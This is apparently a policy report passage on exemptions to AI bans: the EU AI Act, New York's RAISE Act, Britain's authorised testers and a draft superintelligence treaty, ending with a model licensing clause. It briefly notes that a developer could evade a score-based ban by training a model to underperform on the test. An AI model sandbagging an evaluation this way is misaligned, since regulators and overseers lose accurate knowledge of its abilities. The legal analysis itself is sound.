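Employers can reasonably object to the narrow reading. EU law obliges them to protect their staff's health, and burnout is a health problem, yet the guidelines would forbid a tool that detects it early, even if employees wanted it. The usual reply is that an employee cannot freely refuse an employer's request. Wolters Kluwer adds that company wellness programmes are often closely linked to tracking productivity. It lists Emotiv, which lost the Chilean case over brain data, among the developers of products that supposedly reveal employees' mental states. An employee who fears burnout can still see a doctor, who would not report the result to a manager.

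Other critics think the exception is still too loose. Wolters Kluwer warns that technology companies could use the remaining room for interpretation to get around the ban, especially when they monitor stress and attention for safety. The EU's data protection authorities wanted a much wider ban on inferring emotions, with exceptions for "certain well-specified use-cases, namely for health or research purposes". They wanted the health exception to be more specific than "medical reasons".

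The 2026 bans create a different kind of uncertainty for developers, who must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that keep up with a quickly changing state of the art. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that violations carry the Act's highest fines. A developer that releases its model openly also cannot recall the copies when someone finds a way around the filters. Recital 12 partly addresses this concern because corrective measures need only be reasonable for the system and the way its developer released it. A fixed list of safeguards would give developers more certainty but would soon be out of date.

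### Enforcement so far

Companies had to comply with the new bans before they had official guidance. Latvijas Banka notes that the 2025 guidelines do not cover these bans. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The final version could clarify how the bans apply to unconscious patients and to organisations that train detectors.

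On the day the bans took effect, the Commission demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep apps that make sexualised deepfakes from spreading on their platforms (Benton, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, 2026). A day later, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but these sites have no obvious medical exemption to rely on, so wording the exemption better would not take them offline.

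Enforcement is divided between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as systems embedded in the largest online platforms, so it would probably handle a case against Grok. National authorities are responsible for most small apps. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, The Brussels Times reported.

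No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the medical exemptions in Article 5 as of early December 2026. The first case may well concern emotion recognition, because that ban has applied since February 2025 and companies that sell workplace monitoring can plausibly argue that an exemption covers their products.

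## Choices in drafting exemptions to AI bans

Outside the EU, drafters have left room for AI research in different ways. New York explicitly exempts universities, and Britain lets a minister authorise individual testers. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, restricts some research and allows the rest.

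| | New York | Britain | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt work | Academic research on AI models | Testing whether software can make illegal images | Research on specific applications, such as medicine |
| Who decides | The university, at first | The Secretary of State | A technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
| Cap | None on exempt work | None in the Act, but authorisations can carry conditions | Limits on computing, which the technical body can waive |
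| Transfer to others | No rule in the exemption | No rule in the Act, but authorisations can carry conditions | No sharing of prohibited research |

### New York's exclusion for universities

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act regulates the developers of the largest AI models. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer counts as "large" if its corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

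Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate one of these models in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the law does not ban the models outright.

The New York State Senate's *Exceptions* (2026) exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state from the entire law "to the extent such colleges and universities are engaging in academic research" on AI models. If a university trains a model for a study and also sells access to it, only the study is exempt. Under the EU's "sole purpose" test, the university would lose the whole exclusion because of the sales. New York's wording suits institutions that do both, but the two activities have to be separated, and the university does this first because it does not have to apply for the exemption.

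The law also excludes Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions that share computing power, but without requiring that its work be research. Empire AI would have no duties under the law even if it trained a model for a purely commercial partner.

The university exemption probably changes little for now, since few universities could afford training on this scale. California's similar law has no broad, explicit exemption for universities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

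The larger risk is that an exempt university transfers a finished model to a company. Wiley reports that a "frontier developer" is a person who has trained a frontier model, so the company could argue that it had trained nothing and was not a developer. That argument would fail if the company then modified the model, because the operations used in the original training count towards the total. Large developers must renew their disclosure statements when a model changes owner, but an exempt university has no statement to renew.

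### Britain's authorised testers

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making, possessing or supplying software designed or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence had not come into force by August 2026. Because it covers the software itself, it would also apply to people who keep such software to study it.

Older laws against the images themselves already prevented developers from finding out when their safeguards failed or checking whether their fixes worked, according to a government memorandum published by the UK Parliament.

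Section 111 of the Act, in force since 29 June 2026, lets the Secretary of State create defences for people "authorised by the Secretary of State to carry out technology testing activities". The tests must investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to produce prohibited material, or whether the technology can produce it. The Secretary of State can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees. Breaking a condition can be a crime punishable by a fine. The UK government plans to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

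An authorised tester in Britain will know beforehand that the work is lawful, whereas the EU's recital on red-teaming leaves the question to national courts. But the Act allows the minister to make regulations without requiring it, and a tester has no protection under section 111 until the minister has made them and approved that particular tester. A researcher who discovers by accident that a popular image generator makes abuse images would have to stop and apply before investigating further. The two purposes also do not clearly cover generating images to train detection software, and neither does the EU's text.

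Police officers, intelligence staff and Ofcom, the communications regulator, need no authorisation to possess the banned software. They have their own defence, for which they would have to prove in court that they acted for purposes such as investigating crime.

The Act has no rule on what happens to test material afterwards. The government intends to bring together experts in AI and child safety to oversee the testing and prevent illegal content from leaking, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025). Conditions on each authorisation could make these safeguards a legal duty.

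### A draft treaty that restricts research itself

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats research as part of the danger, because better methods let people build equally capable models with fewer chips. Article VIII of its draft treaty restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. A technical body would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" work.

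Research on applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery is "permitted and encouraged", provided it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". A medical purpose is therefore not enough to exempt research. A hospital team that invented a much cheaper way to train general models while trying to read scans would have done restricted research.

The treaty would also ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of New York's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need none. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, the largest group the treaty would leave unmonitored, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

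The technical body could authorise exemptions for safety evaluations, medical technology and other work that its director considers safe, even above the ban's threshold. The draft sets no upper limit on these exemptions, but either the United States or China could veto any of them.

To avoid arguments about motive, the drafters specified that unauthorised development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Prosecutors would not have to prove intent, but the presumption would apply equally to a secret weapons programme and a hospital that miscounted the computing operations it used in training.

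The rule on transfer is the strictest of the three. Governments must not "assist, encourage, or share prohibited research", which includes funding, teaching and publishing it. They would also have to punish researchers who conduct it. To check compliance, officials could interview scientists, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters cite American nuclear law of 1946, under which information about atomic weapons was secret by default, even if a private person discovered it. They acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

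### A clause to redraft

Imagine that a legislator proposes this clause: "No one may train a model above capability X, except for scientific or medical research." X might be a score on a test of how well a model does research without help. Three applicants want to use the exemption:

- A university laboratory wants to train a model above X to study how deception arises in capable systems, and to publish its findings.
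- A hospital wants a model that reads scans and patient records and suggests treatments.
- A company wants a model that can take over most of its AI research, so that it can improve its products faster.

As written, the exemption covers all three. The company does not have to lie, because computer science is a science and the clause does not exclude commercial research.

### Purpose and approval

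The first change is an objective purpose test, borrowed from the whaling case. The exemption would apply only if the design and scale of the training are reasonable for answering a question the applicant has stated in writing.

This stops projects that are much larger than their question requires. The hospital would have to explain why it needs a model above X when a more limited one might read scans just as well. The university would have to write a research plan, which most funders demand anyway. But the company would pass easily, because it could ask whether a model can discover cheaper training methods and design a sensible programme to find out. Unlike Japan's catches, the programme would match its stated aims.

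The second change requires a licensing body independent of the applicant and its funders to approve the training beforehand. The body may approve it only if it finds that a less capable model could not bring the same public benefit and that the benefit exceeds the risk. Lipsitch and Galvani wanted a similar comparison for flu experiments, and the disputes over pathogen research show why a funding agency should not make that judgment.

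The university has a good case if deception appears only in models above X. The hospital has one if smaller models have missed treatable disease. The company might argue that faster AI research will lead to new medicines, and the body would have to weigh a speculative benefit against a speculative danger. Its decision would depend heavily on its members, and many people qualified to serve would have worked for such companies.

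Approval also takes time, which is harder on a small laboratory than on a company with staff to write applications. To avoid delays like those that followed the American suspension of pathogen research, the clause should set a deadline for decisions and keep the old procedure running until the new body can take over.

### Scale and publicity

An approved project may still grow, so the third change limits the applicant and its affiliates to a fixed number of computing operations a year across all their exempt projects. The MIRI drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they found that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. An inspector can, however, check the planned amount of computing in advance.

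The limit has to cover all projects together. Otherwise the company could split one large programme into ten small ones. The chemical weapons treaty leaves a similar gap for small laboratories.

The university's single experiment would probably fit under the cap. The hospital's model would too, but several hospitals that pooled their records to study a rare disease might exceed it. A cap on training is not enough for the company, which could train one model and then run thousands of copies as researchers. The cap must also cover the computing used to run exempt models, which is harder to enforce. The MIRI drafters point out that inspectors can much more easily tell whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous research.

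The fourth change is a public register. Before training starts, the applicant must enter its research question and how much computing it plans to use, and the licensing body must add its reasons for approving the project. The judges in the whaling case relied on a record of this kind, but outsiders had none for the 2014 exemptions in virus research.

According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), New York will publish a list of large developers that have filed disclosure statements, but a list of names would not show the purpose of their research.

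The register would be little burden to the hospital if the entries contained no patient data. The university's scientists may worry that a rival will take their idea. The company would object most, since its research plans are trade secrets. Some technical details could also help other people build dangerous models, so an entry could give a project's purpose and scale without its methods. The register would let outsiders notice if each "research" model came a few months before a similar product, though it would not stop the company's project.

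### Expiry, transfer and false claims

The fifth change ends approval after two years unless the licensing body renews it, the same interval that New York uses for disclosure statements. The inhaler exemption shows that requiring regular applications can push users towards substitutes. The company would have to defend its project again in light of newer evidence about the risks. But the university might have to reapply halfway through a doctoral student's project. The hospital's patients could lose a useful treatment, so the licensing body should be able to extend approval until an adequate substitute exists.

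An end date works less well for software than for inhalers. Patients use up the gas in an inhaler, but a trained model stays on a disk after its licence expires. The clause therefore needs to require the applicant to delete the model or hand it to a custodian. Inspectors could confirm that one copy had been deleted, but they could hardly prove that no other existed.

The sixth change bars anyone from using an exempt model, or unpublished results obtained with it, for a purpose that the licensing body has not approved. One reason for this change is that face photographs used in research have spread into surveillance. The hospital could still use its model to treat patients, the approved purpose, but it could not sell the model to an insurer.

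This change does the most to restrain the company, which wants to automate its research in order to put the results into products. The company would have to tell the licensing body about that plan or give it up. The bar applies however a court defines "scientific research", so it avoids the uncertainty about internal models under the EU AI Act.

The word "unpublished" lets the university share its findings. It also leaves a gap, since the company could publish a new training method and then use it like anyone else. A legislator who mainly fears secret advantages might accept that, because competitors and regulators would learn of the method at the same time. The MIRI drafters would reject it because a published method makes dangerous models cheaper for everyone.

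Either way, the bar would be hard to enforce, as the MegaFace licence was. Engineers can also remember what they learned from an exempt model. Having separate teams and keeping records of who used the model would help, but that would be a considerable burden for a company whose researchers normally work on products too.

The last change is to penalize people who knowingly give the licensing body false information, and to protect those who promptly correct an honest mistake. The American pathogen policy of 2026 is evidence for both measures, because it could penalize honest scientists as well as liars.

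A fine based on revenue would deter a large company better than a fixed one. New York can charge a developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to correct false information in its disclosure statement. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, a full year of these fines would cost less than 0.1% of revenue. The state can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation of some other duties and up to $3 million for later ones, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. A fine on a hospital, however, might come out of money for patients, so it would make more sense to bar the people responsible from future licences.

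### The finished clause

With all seven changes, the clause might read:

> No one may train a model above capability X without a licence. An independent body may license scientific or medical research if (1) the work's design and scale are reasonable for answering a written question; (2) a less capable model could not bring the same public benefit, and the benefit exceeds the risk; (3) the applicant and its affiliates use no more than N operations a year to train and run licensed models; and (4) a public register shows the question, the planned computing and the body's reasons. A licence lasts two years and is renewable. When it ends, the holder must delete the model or give it to an approved custodian. No one may use the model, or unpublished results obtained with it, for any purpose outside the licence. Anyone who knowingly gives the body false information is liable to a penalty proportional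 to revenue. No penalty applies to an honest mistake that is promptly corrected.

The university and the hospital now face nearly the same paperwork as the company, although the company's project is the most likely to speed up dangerous development. Legislators could offer a shorter procedure for smaller projects. The draft treaty similarly lets its technical body create a "presumption of approval" for medical and other safe work that stays below the upper limit.

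A legislator who wanted a shorter clause could not keep only the cheapest parts, because some of them depend on others. Without a licensing body, for example, nobody would check renewals or notice false statements. The register would still be useful on its own, because journalists and courts could compare its entries with what applicants later did.

### Precise rules and broad standards

The finished clause combines rules and standards. The cap and the two-year limit are rules, because the legislator decides what they require before anyone acts. "Reasonable" and "the benefit exceeds the risk" are standards, because someone has to determine what they require in each case.

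*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of legal rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to create, because drafters must determine in advance what the law requires. Standards usually cost more to use, because people have to work out what they mean before acting, and a court may have to do so again afterwards. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

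Suppose 100 laboratories each spend €20,000 a year on legal advice about what a "reasonable" standard requires, or €2 million a year in total. A precise rule might cost €5 million to research and negotiate, and almost nothing to apply, so it would pay for itself in two and a half years. But if the rule went out of date every year and legislators had to rewrite it at the same cost, the standard would be cheaper.

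Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate choice. A rule can be simple, like the chemical weapons treaty's limit of one tonne, and a standard can be detailed, like the eight criteria that American reviewers applied to pathogen research from 2017. A simple rule tends to prohibit some harmless conduct and allow some harmful conduct. The cap in the redrafted clause could block a large but harmless hospital model while allowing a smaller, more dangerous one whose developers had found an efficient training method. More detail can reduce these errors, but a more detailed rule takes more work to write and follow.

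Precise lists become outdated especially quickly in AI. The MIRI drafters cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 10^22 in a little over four years. Training that the draft treaty initially bans would then fall below the monitoring threshold. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold. The treaty's restrictions on research are meant to slow this process, but New York has a fixed threshold and no such restrictions.

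By comparison, the lists in the chemical weapons treaty went unchanged for their first 22 years, while the treaty's general purpose criterion covered new agents.

Definitions of techniques can also leave gaps. The original RAISE Act covered "distilled" models, which developers train to imitate a larger model at much lower cost. The final definition leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The developer of the larger model still has duties, but a distilled copy could have many of the same abilities without counting as a frontier model. If a ban is based on a test score, a developer could get around it by training a model to do badly on that test.

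A standard adapts better, since what is "reasonable" can change with the evidence. But a company can interpret it in its own favor, particularly when the company knows more than the regulator about its models and costs. A standard can also take a long time to enforce, as it did in the whaling case.

Drafters can put the standard in the law and the numbers in a list that officials can update. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds and the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. The British Act similarly lets the Secretary of State change the list of offences to which the testing defence applies.

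Frequent updates make rules less predictable and therefore harder for laboratories to follow, and each revision gives companies another chance to lobby for a wider exemption, as isotope producers did in 2005. Legislators could leave less to argue about by making the cap fall by two-thirds each year unless the licensing body found that progress had slowed. But the cap could not keep falling indefinitely. After ten years, a cap that began at 10^24 operations would have fallen to what a single H100 chip can do in about five hours, and enforcing it would mean monitoring computers in ordinary university departments.
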